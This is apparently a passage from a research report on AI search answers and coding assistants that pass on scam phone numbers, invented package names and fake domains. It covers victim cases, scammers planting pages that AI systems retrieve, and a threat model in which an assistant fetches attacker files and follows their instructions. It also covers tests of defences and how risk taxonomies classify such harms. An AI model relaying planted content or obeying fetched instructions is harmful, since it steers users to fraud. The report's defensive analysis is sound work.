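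Anyone with access to a few models could easily run this check by asking them common questions about cleaning up JavaScript code and counting how often they recommend unused-imports. Newer models may have been trained on reports about the package, so the test should include models from before August 2025, when the campaign began. Churilov's 13 npm names with a malware history may already include some from PhantomRaven, but the paper doesn't list them. A positive result would show that the models' mistakes could have led people to the malware, but not whether the attacker chose the names for that reason.

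## Case reports: scam phone numbers in AI search and chatbots

Registration records show which names strangers have taken, but they seldom identify anyone who was harmed as a result. By contrast, several people have described how a phone number in an AI answer led them to a scammer. Security companies have also found false pages of the kind that feed such answers, but no one has reliably measured how often this happens or how much it costs.

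### Alex Rivlin's call

The best-documented case appears in The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025). Alex Rivlin, the head of a Las Vegas real estate business, wanted a shuttle in Venice to take him to his cruise ship. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's phone number in the company's app, so he searched Google for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa", according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*. Rivlin says the AI Overview highlighted a number, and he called it.

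The person who answered knew what the shuttles cost and where they picked people up. When Rivlin questioned some of the fees and gratuities, the person explained them persuasively and offered to waive the shuttle fee. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. An unfamiliar company name on the charge bothered him, but he only recognised the fraud the next day, when two more false charges appeared. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed, though it isn't clear whether that included the $768.

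The claim that the AI Overview gave the number as Royal Caribbean's rests on Rivlin's own account, which he first told in a Facebook video. But the Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst of search services, found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number as the customer service line of other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. Competing companies are very unlikely to share a phone line, so this finding makes Rivlin's account credible and leaves little doubt that an opportunist held the number.

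The AI answer only led Rivlin to call. A well-prepared scammer then talked him into paying, even though he asked sensible questions. In the formula for expected loss, r is the share of users who act on the error. For phone scams, it combines the share who call with the share of callers who pay, and a scammer's skill affects only the second.

### When the model confirms a number

In 2024 Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, misled Dave Gaudreau, a former provincial politician in Manitoba, Canada, about a support number he had already found. heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* relays his account from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Gaudreau wanted help moving his Facebook app to a new phone and found the number through an ordinary search. He suspected a scam, so he asked Meta AI whether the number was real. It replied that the number was legitimate and that Meta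 listed it as a support contact, but Meta offers its users no phone support.

Gaudreau called, and the supposed support worker got him to install another app on his phone. The thieves then used his PayPal account to buy a $500 Apple gift card and tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card, but his bank blocked the purchase. His wife became suspicious, and he ended the call. PayPal refunded the $500.

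The evidence here is better than in Rivlin's case because Gaudreau had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and when the CBC called the number, a man posing as Facebook support picked up. Meta still told the CBC that it couldn't verify the false answer.

The case also comes closer than any other to showing that the model's error made a difference. Gaudreau had already found the number through ordinary search but was holding back from calling it. He told the CBC that once the answer came from inside Facebook's own app, he had no reason to doubt it. He might have called anyway, but the chatbot's false answer removed his doubt and so raised r in the formula.

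The model also confirmed a scam number for a cautious user. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggested that some people habitually check what they read and others never do. A scammer would normally expect to lose the people who check, but some of them can be fooled too if a model wrongly confirms the number.

Willison (2024), in *Man caught in scam*, calls the answer "a total hallucination". That may be right, but neither account shows whether the chatbot searched the web. If it did, it could have found the page that had misled Gaudreau. It could also have accepted the suggestion in his question. In the package tests, models accepted false names from the user far more often than they invented names, and they may do the same with phone numbers.

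Willison also argues that no number of disclaimers can prevent such misunderstandings when a company puts its name on a chatbot. The argument is particularly strong here because Gaudreau asked Meta's product about Meta. But people also ask general search services this kind of question. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* reports that the writer's partner received a scam email and an AI Overview treated it as genuine. A Google spokesperson replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews are helpful and factual.

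### Companies with no phone line

Like some Facebook users, a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery delivery service, called a support line that doesn't exist, according to a Reddit post relayed by Android Central. The number came from Google's AI answer. The person on the line asked the customer to share their phone's screen and then to accept a payment request. The customer hung up and later found that Instamart offers support only by chat.

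This account is anonymous and second-hand, but Tech Edition (2025) adds details that others could check. Swiggy states on its website that it has no official customer care lines and warns of fake numbers. Google's AI Mode correctly answered that Swiggy mainly resolves problems in its app, but it also listed phone numbers. Tech Edition also mentions a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for a Swiggy call centre, but it is unclear whether he read an AI answer or an ordinary result.

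Companies without phone support are probably easy to impersonate in AI search. A search for an airline's number can find the real one, which appears on the airline's own site and many others. If a company has no phone number, a search for one will mostly turn up planted pages and honest mistakes. To answer correctly, a model has to reject the question's premise and say that there is no number.

Some banks now warn their customers about such answers. The British bank NatWest, in *How scammers are seeking to influence AI query results in their favour*, tells customers to take contact details directly from the organisation they want to reach. The article describes someone who asked a chatbot how to get a refund from a company and received a phone number and a script for the call. The person called, gave a name and address, and hung up only when asked for a routing number, the code that identifies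 an American bank. NatWest edited this account to keep the person anonymous, so outsiders can't check it. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* reports that other banks and credit unions are giving similar warnings.

### The planted pages

Victims see only the answer. Security companies have looked for the pages that supply the numbers, and they have found a lot of them.

In July 2025, ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* reported that when its analysts searched for a way to contact a travel company, one of the first results was a document with false contact details on the University of Michigan's file-sharing service. Someone had uploaded dozens more such documents within 24 hours, covering companies in several industries.

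Woodard (2025) reported in *Engine Fault* that the security company Cyjax found more than 150 fake support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. All of them gave the same phone number, which suggests a single operator. The pages could not receive email and did not ask for passwords, so their purpose was evidently to make people call.

Cyjax shows that there are many false pages, but its evidence that they reached AI answers is thin. It consists of one Reddit post by someone who asked how to contact United Airlines and got the same number from Google's AI. The poster called, but hung up when a person answered at once, with no queue or recorded menu. Marcia Hannon also got straight through when she tried to reach Swiss, another of the 14 airlines. An immediate answer from a company that usually keeps people waiting may be one of the few warning signs a caller gets.

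In December 2025, Aurascape, a company that sells security for businesses using AI, published direct evidence that AI systems give people scam phone numbers. Its researchers asked an AI assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, for the official Emirates reservations number and received a scam number. When they asked how to book a British Airways flight, they got the same number, described as a "commonly used" reservations line. Google's AI Overview gave several false numbers for Emirates, with step-by-step booking instructions.

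Aurascape didn't state in its announcement how many questions the researchers asked, so readers can't tell from it whether these answers were typical. Gizmodo ran a few quick tests after the report came out and got no false numbers. ZeroFox had described much the same thing five months before Aurascape, and Cyjax two months before, though Aurascape believes it found the first real campaign of this kind.

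Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI Overview that gave a scam number as a contact for Apple Pay users. The campaign used false documents on 14 websites that scammers had probably broken into, including those of local governments and universities. Graphika, which sells monitoring of such operations, traced the number to nearly identical scams going back to at least November 2016, years before AI Overview existed. The new feature gave the scam another audience, some of it especially vulnerable because the campaign targeted people trying to report a fraud they had already suffered.

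#### How a false number gets into an answer

AI search favours pages that seem relevant to the question and come from sources it rates as reliable. Scammers therefore put their numbers on reputable sites, either by breaking into them or by posting in public sections such as reviews and comments. They also write in the words a customer would use. If the same number appears in several places, it looks well supported.

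That support is weak when one person wrote all the pages. If a search service retrieved five of the Cyjax pages, it would have five matching statements but only one source. The Post points out that ordinary search has the same weakness. A service would need a way to recognise that the pages share an author, or to check who owns the number.

Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead researcher, stresses that the model isn't inventing anything in these cases: "Attackers are quietly rewriting the web that AI systems read." The error with the Salem police line was different because Google's AI apparently made up a number, and a model that never did that could still pass on all the planted ones.

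Aurascape also found answers that gave the correct number but cited pages containing scam numbers. Its researchers expect some of these answers to become incorrect later. That is plausible, but the finding could also mean that the systems often choose correctly between conflicting pages.

Taking pages down helps only slowly. Globes reported that the Israeli researchers found thousands of new false posts a day on government, university and social media sites. Even after a site removes a post, AI systems can still get the number from archived copies. OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages that had supplied the cruise number appeared to be gone, but that ChatGPT's information can take time to update.

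### How little false material it takes

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether a single page could change what AI systems tell people, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs on his personal website, which gets few visitors. He put himself first and cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact. He also invented a story about traffic police who were famous for hula-hooping, and the AI Overview repeated it when his interviewer searched for them during the interview.

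Nobody else had written about either subject, so Germain's pages had no competition. This makes his test a good model for a company with no phone line, but a poor one for a large airline. Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, did face competition when she published a rival ranking with herself in first place, and the AI system she was trying to influence continued to name Germain. He thinks this was because several other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which explained that the claim was false.

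So one page may be enough where nothing contradicts it, but an opportunist trying to displace an established fact probably needs many. That would explain why Cyjax found more than 150 pages for one phone number. It also suggests that unusual questions are easier to exploit than common ones, even when they concern a famous company. Many pages give Royal Caribbean's main number, but fewer will match a search for a 24-hour American line.

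### What a written answer removes

A list of links gives users some clues about whether a phone number is real, though they have to notice them. In 2024, Ovide found what looked like scam numbers for Delta and Coinbase in Google's ordinary results. The text had odd fonts, and the website named beneath each number belonged to neither company. The correct numbers were at the very top of the page, where users could compare them with the suspicious ones.

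An AI model rewrites everything in its answer in the same clean style. The Cyjax pages were plain, unformatted text, and one of them repeated its phone number nine times. Many people who opened that page would have wondered why an airline had published it, but a summary would have shown them the number in a normal sentence. The false number may also appear alongside correct advice, as in the Apple Pay case, where Graphika suggests that users may not notice they are no longer dealing with the official company.

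The user can still open the sources, but Pew found that people did so in only 1% of visits to results pages with an AI summary. Opening a source may not help much either. Germain points out that the cited page sometimes doesn't contain the information, and his interviewer had often been unable to find it. A document on a real university's website may also make a false number look more trustworthy.

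The old list of links wasn't safe either. Ovide found the Delta and Coinbase numbers in a box of suggested questions and answers, which also showed them apart from their original pages. Many of the fake support sites that Srinivasan and colleagues collected looked professional. An AI-written answer removes clues that helped some users, though we don't know how many.

### How often the numbers are wrong

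The most quoted figure comes from Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. Seer is a marketing agency that helps companies influence how they appear in AI answers, so it benefits if readers think those answers are unreliable. It asked seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, 178 questions about the phone numbers of named brands. The systems gave a number 91% of the time.

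Seer then compared the numbers with three references.

| Reference | Share of numbers that matched |
|---|---|
| The company's listing in Google's business directory | 27% |
| The company's customer service pages | 64% |
| The page that the AI answer cited | 93% |

The 36% is the share of numbers that didn't appear on the customer service pages Seer had collected. If Seer had used Google's directory as its standard, the headline error rate would have been 73%. Large companies have many phone lines, so a number missing from a particular page can still reach the right company. Seer gives the example of the hotel group IHG, for which different AI systems gave different numbers, and accepts that all of them may have been genuine.

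Seer did not report how many of the numbers belonged to scammers. A scam number shouldn't appear on a company's own customer service page, so nearly all scam numbers would be among the 36%. They could make up a large part of that group or none of it, so the figure is an upper limit for scam numbers in this sample, not an estimate.

The breakdown by system doesn't fit the total either. Seer's accuracy figures range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. An average can't be lower than the lowest figure in it, so these can't average to the overall 64%. They don't fit the 27% or the 93% either. Seer may have calculated them from a different set of answers, but it doesn't explain the mismatch, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing a chatbot.

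The 93% figure is more informative. When an answer cited a page, the phone number was nearly always on that page, so the systems were mostly copying numbers rather than inventing them. Third-party sites made up 59% of the cited sources, and many of them let the public add or edit information. This fits the investigators' account of planted numbers, although an outdated directory listing would look the same in Seer's data.

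A useful study would draw its questions from people's real searches, then find out who answers each phone number the AI gives. It should count official lines, outdated lines, independent agencies and scammers separately. It would also need to include unusual questions, since AI answers seem to go wrong most easily on those.

### Losses, and whether ordinary search would have done the same

| Who was called | What the AI system did | How far the scam got | Reported outcome |
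|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Caribbean (Rivlin) | Gave the number | A $768 payment and two false charges | Charges reversed |
| Facebook (Gaudreau) | Confirmed a number he had found | A $500 gift card | PayPal refunded him |
| Swiggy Instamart | Gave the number | A payment request | No loss reported |
| United Airlines | Gave the number | The caller hung up at once | No loss reported |
| The company in NatWest's account | Gave the number and a script | The caller gave a name and address | No loss reported |

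It is not clear that any of the callers in these five cases ended up losing money. The large losses on record come from ordinary search or from cases where AI's role is unknown. In Ovide's example, a man lost $100,000 in a scam that began with a Google listing. *SCAMSPLAINER* (2025), a Fact Crescendo article about false numbers on Google Search and Google Maps, describes a man from Thane, India, who lost 480,000 rupees after calling a fake airline helpline.

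Five cases can't show that AI answers lead to smaller losses, because chance and publicity determine which cases we hear about. Rivlin's case reached the Post because he made a video and Blumenthal happened to see it. People who are ashamed, or who don't know that an AI system supplied the number, are less likely to appear in case reports. Globes reports that many of the call centres offer to carry out the task, such as changing a flight, but charge far more than the official price. A customer who gets the new ticket may just think the airline is expensive and never realise that anything went wrong.

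The cases also don't show how many people have been scammed or how much money has been lost in total. Couch-Friedman doesn't say how many travellers come to her after calling a false number, or how many of them got it from an AI answer rather than a link. Banks and card companies absorb some of the losses, so victims' accounts would understate the total even if everyone came forward. Ovide notes that Google doesn't say how often false listings trick people.

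We also don't know whether ordinary search would have misled the same people. The number Rivlin called was on at least one web forum, so he might have found it in a list of links. ZeroFox found its false document among the top ordinary results. But the list might have put the correct number first, as it did for Delta and Coinbase. Researchers could test this by running the same searches with and without the AI summary and recording where the scam number appears in each. They would then need to show people both versions and see which number people would call, because a false number at the bottom of a list is less dangerous than the same number in a summary.

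### Replies and attempted fixes

Google must have known about the problem when Rivlin's case became public. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from May 2025, listed customer support scams first among current trends. Asked about Rivlin, a Google spokesman told the Post that AI Overviews and search results are effective at leading people to official information for common searches. He said Google had "taken action" on several of the numbers the reporter had found and was working on broader improvements for "rarer queries like these".

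The distinction between common and rare searches is reasonable and fits what Germain's test suggests, but rare searches can add up to a large total. If people asked 50 unusual questions about each of the 374 brands in the Israeli study, and asked each question 100 times a month (both the 50 and the 100 are invented figures), that would make 1.87 million searches a month.

Lily Ray, a search specialist who spoke to the Post, would prefer Google not to show AI Overviews when people search for a company's number. That would have protected Rivlin. It might not have helped a Reddit user who, Android Authority reports, asked how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking and got a scam number in the AI Overview. A rule that covers only searches for phone numbers would miss questions like this, so Google would also have to check the numbers in its answers.

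Ray and Blumenthal also want Google to take phone numbers only from its databases of vetted business information. This would exclude hacked university pages and forum posts, but the databases also have weaknesses. In 2024 Blumenthal and his collaborators tried to change the phone number in a Google listing he controlled for a fictitious laptop repair business. Their false number appeared in Google's results on the third attempt, after about 22 minutes. Google said at the time that it uses several signals to judge whether such changes are legitimate. A large airline's listing is presumably harder to alter, but small businesses may have little protection.

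Perplexity seems to have chosen a more cautious approach, at least for some questions. When Gizmodo asked it for the Emirates number after Aurascape's report, it declined to give one, explained that many of the numbers online belonged to third parties, and pointed to the airline's website. Perplexity's answers vary, so one exchange doesn't establish that it had changed its system. Declining to give a number would keep planted numbers from reaching users, but it also withholds correct ones, and it still depends on the model giving the right web address.

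Meta responded to Gaudreau by saying that its chatbot can sometimes be wrong and that the company is constantly working to improve it. When the Israeli researchers contacted some of the companies being impersonated, most replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so they had neither the power nor the responsibility to deal with the problem.

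## Tests of defences

Companies and critics have mostly just suggested fixes for scam phone numbers, but researchers have tested defences against invented package names, and some cut the error rate to a few percent or to zero. In the formula for expected loss, a defence can lower e by keeping the false name out of the answer, r by stopping the user or agent before the download, or c by keeping the name away from opportunists. Most of the tested defences rely on a list of existing names, which doesn't show whether a package is genuine or a trap.

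### What an existence check misses

The simplest defence looks up each package name in the registry and blocks any that it doesn't find.

| Name the model gives | Result of the lookup | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, and nobody has registered it | Not found | Blocks the error |
| Invented, and an opportunist has registered it | Found | Lets the trap through |
| A real public package | Found | Lets it through correctly |
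| A company's private package | Not found | False alarm |

Looking up a package's name in the registry adds little safety at the moment of installation. If nobody has registered the name, the installation would fail anyway, and if an opportunist has registered it, the package passes the check. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) calls a registry lookup "structurally blind" to a name that an opportunist has already registered.

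The check is more useful before a false name gets into instructions that people and agents will follow for months. In Eriksen's example, a command with an invented name had spread to 237 code repositories before he claimed the name. Looking up the name when the model first wrote the command could have prevented that.

The age of the list also matters, because a list saved on a fixed date blocks every name registered later. In Churilov's study, strangers registered 25 invented names in the six months after April 2026. A tool using a list from that April would have blocked all 25, but also every genuine package published since. Updating the list lets in the strangers' packages along with the genuine ones, so a tool with a current list needs another way to judge new names.

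### Defences in the model

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stops a model from writing unlisted package names in Python install commands. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. When PackMonitor detects the start of an install command, it sets the probability of a token to zero if that token can't lead to one of the 706,618 names on a PyPI list. It does this for as long as the model is writing package names.

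Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five small open models, using a program that generates coding questions likely to make models invent package names. The share of recommended packages that were invented fell from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, about 0.6 seconds at most, and scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, did not change.

The rate of invented names is zero partly by definition, because the list that restricts the model also decides what counts as invented. The unchanged scores are also weak reassurance, since short programming problems seldom call for an install command and PackMonitor would rarely have intervened. When the model can't write an invented name, it has to write a listed one instead, which may belong to an unrelated package. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the replacements suited the task.

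PackMonitor still compares well with fine-tuning, an earlier approach that trains the model further on examples without invented names. In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced one model's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor only on install commands in chat answers. PackMonitor doesn't yet cover the files that list a project's required packages, or the work of coding agents. Whoever runs the model has to build it in, so customers of a commercial chatbot can't add it themselves.

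#### Making false names less likely

Other defences let the model write any name but try to make false ones rarer. Djire and colleagues compared seven of them on eight small open models. The most effective was retrieval, which searches the registry for packages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The simplest was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token instead of choosing with some randomness. The table gives the average share of recommended packages that did not exist, counting each model equally.

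| Language | No defence | Retrieval | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 19.4% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 18.2% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 30.3% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 34.7% |
| All four | 29.7% | 18.1% | 25.6% |

Retrieval cut the rate by about half in Python and by about two thirds in Ruby and Rust, but raised it for seven of the eight models in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect the npm index or the retrieval settings, but didn't establish the cause. Liu and colleagues also tried retrieval in Python, where it lowered the rate by at most 2.6 percentage points and slightly raised it for one model. The benefit evidently depends on how the developer sets up retrieval, so the average in the table doesn't reliably predict how much a particular product would gain.

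A defence can also lower the error rate by making the model recommend fewer or less useful packages. Djire and colleagues therefore scored how well the recommendations suited the task by comparing them with the package each question was based on and others with similar descriptions. Greedy decoding scored best, although the ranking seems to leave out retrieval. Scores were low throughout, and on average the models recommended the package the question was based on only about 23% of the time, though some of their other suggestions may also have worked.

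Some of the more elaborate methods damaged the code itself. One of them, nudging, lets a second model replace tokens when the first is uncertain. It left syntax errors in 29% of one model's Rust programs.

None of the defences was reliable when the question already contained a false name. Retrieval and self-refinement, in which the model reviews its own answer, did best in these tests. Even with retrieval, between 11% and 87% of the recommended packages did not exist, depending on the model and language.

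#### Adaptive unlearning

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) retrain the model so that it doesn't need a list to check package names against when people use it. They call their method adaptive unlearning. The model answers coding questions and names the packages it needs, and a program looks up each name in a saved PyPI list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the answer close to what it was. When a question stops producing false names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it. This keeps the model from learning to avoid false names only on those exact questions.

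The share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on coding tests rose by 1.6 points, and the larger model's fell by 4.2.

The starting rates are high because the team picked 20 training questions that produced many invented names. The 40 test questions were rewordings of those 20, so the results show that the effect holds when questions are rephrased, but not that it extends to new tasks.

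The paper's measurements only partly support calling the method "surgical", as its title does. The team measured statistically how far the model's output had moved from the original. In the smaller model, ordinary code barely moved, but answers to general instructions moved about 70% as far as answers about packages. The paper doesn't report whether those general answers got better or worse.

Adaptive unlearning has a version of the existence problem, which Spracklen and colleagues call oracle poisoning. If an opportunist has already registered a name the model invented, the lookup labels it as real, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the opportunist's package. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. They therefore advise using a registry list that somebody has checked for such names, which is hard to do because PyPI has hundreds of thousands of packages.

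Churilov's count of later registrations suggests that this would be rare, but a poisoned name could do more damage through the retrained model than through a filter. A filter stops passing the name as soon as somebody corrects the list, but the retrained model would keep recommending it until the next round of training.

### Checks before the download

A model can also use a tool after choosing a name. Spira and colleagues recorded whether a coding assistant searched the web before downloading a project. Among the 1,381 runs that produced a usable address, the address was wrong in 6.6% of runs with a search and 99.1% of runs without one.

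The assistant decided when to search, so the comparison was not randomised, and the runs without a search may have involved harder requests. But all the runs concerned the same five projects, most or all of them too new for the models to know well, and it is hard to see what other than searching could explain so large a gap.

The assistant skipped the search in 32% of these runs, and whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request. A product could fix this by always searching, which would add some delay that Spira and colleagues didn't measure. Searching didn't solve every case, though. For one project whose name collided with another's, all three models still gave a wrong address about half the time, even with a phrasing that worked well for most other projects.

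How well a search works also depends on what is on the web. Spira and colleagues didn't test this defence against fake projects designed to rank highly in the results. Perplexity searches the web, and it still put a fake Wells Fargo page first. If opportunists start promoting copies of new projects, the error rate after a search could rise well above 6.6%.

#### Judging packages that exist

A tool has to examine the package as well as the name to catch a name that an opportunist has registered. *Names Can Hurt* describes a detector with two layers. The first looks up the name on PyPI, and the second assesses an existing package mainly by its maintainers and GitHub link. If the detector flags a name, the system prompts the model to try again and then passes the request to a larger model.

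The system ended without a flagged name on 228 of 300 requests (76%). The first model did this on its first attempt for 186 of them, a retry fixed 28 more, and the larger model fixed the other 14. The user would see a warning on the remaining 72 requests. The system flagged few names in routine work. The first model ran out of attempts on none of the 20 data engineering requests, compared with 73% of the 30 requests in the group most likely to provoke false names.

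The larger model, which came from the same family as the first, failed on 71 of the 85 requests it received, often by inventing the same names. A model from another company would probably have done better, though it might still have repeated some of the names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

A lookup alone would have passed half of the names that the detector flagged. Nobody inspected those packages, so this doesn't show that the second layer caught any traps. According to the paper, genuine new packages will probably look suspicious for months after publication. An opportunist could add a GitHub link in a few minutes, and the paper's tests didn't include packages with faked details.

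Hillah and colleagues use similar signals, such as a package's age and whether it names an author, but their detector gives a probability instead of a verdict. A company could then block the most likely traps and send doubtful cases to a person. In 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models, these signals added ten flags to those from the registry lookup. All ten concerned the same two packages, and the detector put the probability of a problem at about 30%. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either package is malicious. With only ten added flags, false alarms would be few, but none of the flags was a confirmed trap, so the test can't show how many traps the detector would catch.

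### Registry rules and reserved names

Registries can prevent the harm by refusing to let strangers register a name, which protects users of every model, even those unaware of the problem. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some different spellings as the same name. Churilov's earlier list had 109 or 121 Python names, depending on which of the paper's counts is right, and these rules left 41 of them open to registration. Roughly two thirds were already unavailable, including a few that belonged to existing packages.

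npm's holding placeholders make a name harmless, but only after somebody has published malware under it. An existence check would also count a placeholder as a real package, and a model trained with npm's list as its guide could learn to recommend it.

Registries and software publishers could also reserve the wrong names that models use. The names that all five of Churilov's models invented account for so many of the mistakes that a short list could cover a large part of the problem. Where such a name closely resembles a registered package, that package's publisher would be an obvious choice to hold it. Reserving the other 2,178 names in Churilov's test would take far more work.

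Reserving a name can also hide the mistake. An installation that used to fail with a clear error now succeeds but delivers an empty package, so the programmer may not notice anything wrong until the code breaks. An alias that displays the correct name would reduce this problem.

Researchers also need somewhere to send their lists. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that its support site redirected such reports to a bug-bounty programme unsuited to academic findings.

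### Brands' web addresses

Brands can try the same approach by buying the domains that models invent. Netcraft, which sells monitoring and takedown services as the alternative, calls this impractical. "The variations are infinite, and LLMs will always invent new ones," the company said, according to Information Security Buzz, a news site.

The number of domains worth buying may be manageable, although the objection is right about complete protection. Netcraft's test produced 28 unregistered, parked or empty domains for 50 brands, or about one for every two brands. Unit 42 used prompts designed to provoke errors and found many more. Its conflicting figures imply either at most 96 free domains per brand or about 274. At an assumed price of $10 each a year, 274 domains would cost $2,740 a year, which a large bank could easily afford but a small credit union might hesitate to pay.

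Whether buying a few of the wrong addresses would protect most users depends on how often models repeat each one. Netcraft and Unit 42 both counted each distinct address once, so their figures don't show how often each was repeated.

A watchlist costs less because the brand waits to see which domains somebody registers. Unit 42 described five new registrations from its watchlist, four of which led to attacks, but the rate of false alarms is unknown because Unit 42 chose which cases to publish. A watchlist also leaves users exposed from when a fake site opens until it is removed.

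Gal Moyal of Noma Security told Information Security Buzz that AI products should check who owns a domain before they recommend it as a login page. Moyal also suggested comparing addresses with lists of known malicious sites, which would miss a newly opened site. The ownership check could catch a new site, but it needs a reliable record of every brand's domains. The article gives no test results for either idea.

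### Verified phone numbers

For phone numbers, the equivalent is Ray and Blumenthal's proposal that AI search give only numbers from a verified source. Seer's survey gives a rough idea of how many numbers this would reject, though it didn't test the defence. A rule that accepted only numbers in Google's business directory would have rejected 73% of those the AI systems gave, and one based on companies' customer service pages would have rejected 36%. Some of the rejected numbers were probably genuine.

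The benefit is harder to estimate, because Seer didn't count how many of the numbers belonged to scammers. The verified source would need protection from false edits like the one Blumenthal's team made to a Google listing. It would also have to record which companies have no phone line. Otherwise, a search for Facebook's support number would find nothing in the verified data, and the AI system might search the open web instead, where scammers have planted their numbers.

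## How threat models classify these harms

Some of the defences above would be simple to adopt, such as making a coding assistant search the web before it downloads a project. Whether a company adopts them depends partly on its threat model, which sets out what the company wants to protect, from whom, and which failures it counts as security problems. Three-party harms fit badly into most existing classification schemes, which tend to record either the model's error or the criminal's attack, but not how the two combine. In 2026, ten companies and projects replied to a report of such errors, and seven of them said it was out of scope or not a vulnerability.

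That report came from Spira and colleagues. In their threat model, the assets to protect are the user's computer and data. The attacker can see which projects and skills are popular and can register an unclaimed name on a public site, but cannot send the victim anything. The failure occurs when the user's assistant fetches the attacker's files and follows the instructions in them.

The developers of NanoClaw, one of the assistants in the study, define a security failure differently. They run each agent in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, and assume that anyone who gets access to an agent can take all the data it can reach. They aim to protect the rest of the computer and the other agents. The attack succeeded in every trial by the standard of Spira and colleagues, but it was not a failure by the developers' standard because it never left the container.

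### Accident, misuse or structure

AI risk researchers often divide harms into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives. A three-party harm starts as an accident that neither the provider nor the user intended, then becomes a crime when someone else exploits it for profit. Calling the harm an accident leaves out the person who profits.

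Misuse doesn't fit either, since the opportunist may never use the model. A scammer who posts a false phone number for an airline needs only a web page and a phone. In the invented-name form, the opportunist may query a model to learn which names it invents. A flowchart in an article published by USENIX, a computing association, shows the model producing the same false name twice, first for the attacker and later for the victim. But the attacker can ask the same questions as any programmer, so a provider that checks accounts for misuse might find nothing wrong.

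Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the categories of misuse and accident both focus attention on the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and surroundings that made the harm likely. Their example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers, who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off the emergency brake because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look bad.

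One could ask similar questions about a coding assistant that sometimes downloads a project without searching first. If its developers made searching optional to keep the product fast, competition would be part of the cause, though nobody has shown that they did.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest that a risk can be recognised as structural if changing one person's or company's behaviour would leave it about the same. Three-party harms only partly meet this test. If the police arrest one opportunist, another can claim the next invented name. If one provider retrains its model, other companies' models will still produce many of the same names. But a registry that reserves a name protects everyone, so a single organisation can sometimes make a large difference.

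The choice of category also affects who gets the blame. In the forum debate *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another participant places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. The debate is about threats to humanity's survival, but the point also applies on a smaller scale. If a provider knows its model keeps giving the same dangerous wrong answer and could easily prevent it, the resulting harm no longer fits comfortably under "accident".

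### One cause for each risk

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified each by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after the system's release. Each risk gets exactly one label for each of these three questions. They attributed 42% of the risks they coded to AI systems and 38% to humans.

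In a three-party harm, an AI makes an unintentional mistake and a person intentionally exploits it. Slattery and colleagues' scheme for classifying AI risks has an "Other" label for risks that arise from interaction between humans and AI, but the label also covers risks whose source is ambiguous or unstated. About 21% of the coded risks received this label. Marking a three-party harm as "Other" for both cause and intent would be correct but would tell readers almost nothing about it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies such interactions, and add that the frameworks they reviewed rarely explain them.

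*Incident 731* in the AI Incident Database covers package names that AI models invented, including huggingface-cli. Using the scheme from Slattery and colleagues, a program classified the incident as misinformation that an AI system caused unintentionally after release. This classification leaves out the third party who exploits the mistake. That is partly defensible, because Lanyado, who claimed huggingface-cli, was a researcher and his package was empty. But the entry describes attackers who register invented names, and its title mentions "Potential Malware".

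The AI Incident Database again gives misinformation as the main category for a scam phone number in Google's AI Overview, but it adds fraud as a secondary one. This is an improvement, since people looking for fraud may now find the case. The fraud category still fits imperfectly, because Slattery and colleagues define it as using AI systems to gain an advantage over others, and a scammer who plants a number on a university's website uses Google's AI only indirectly.

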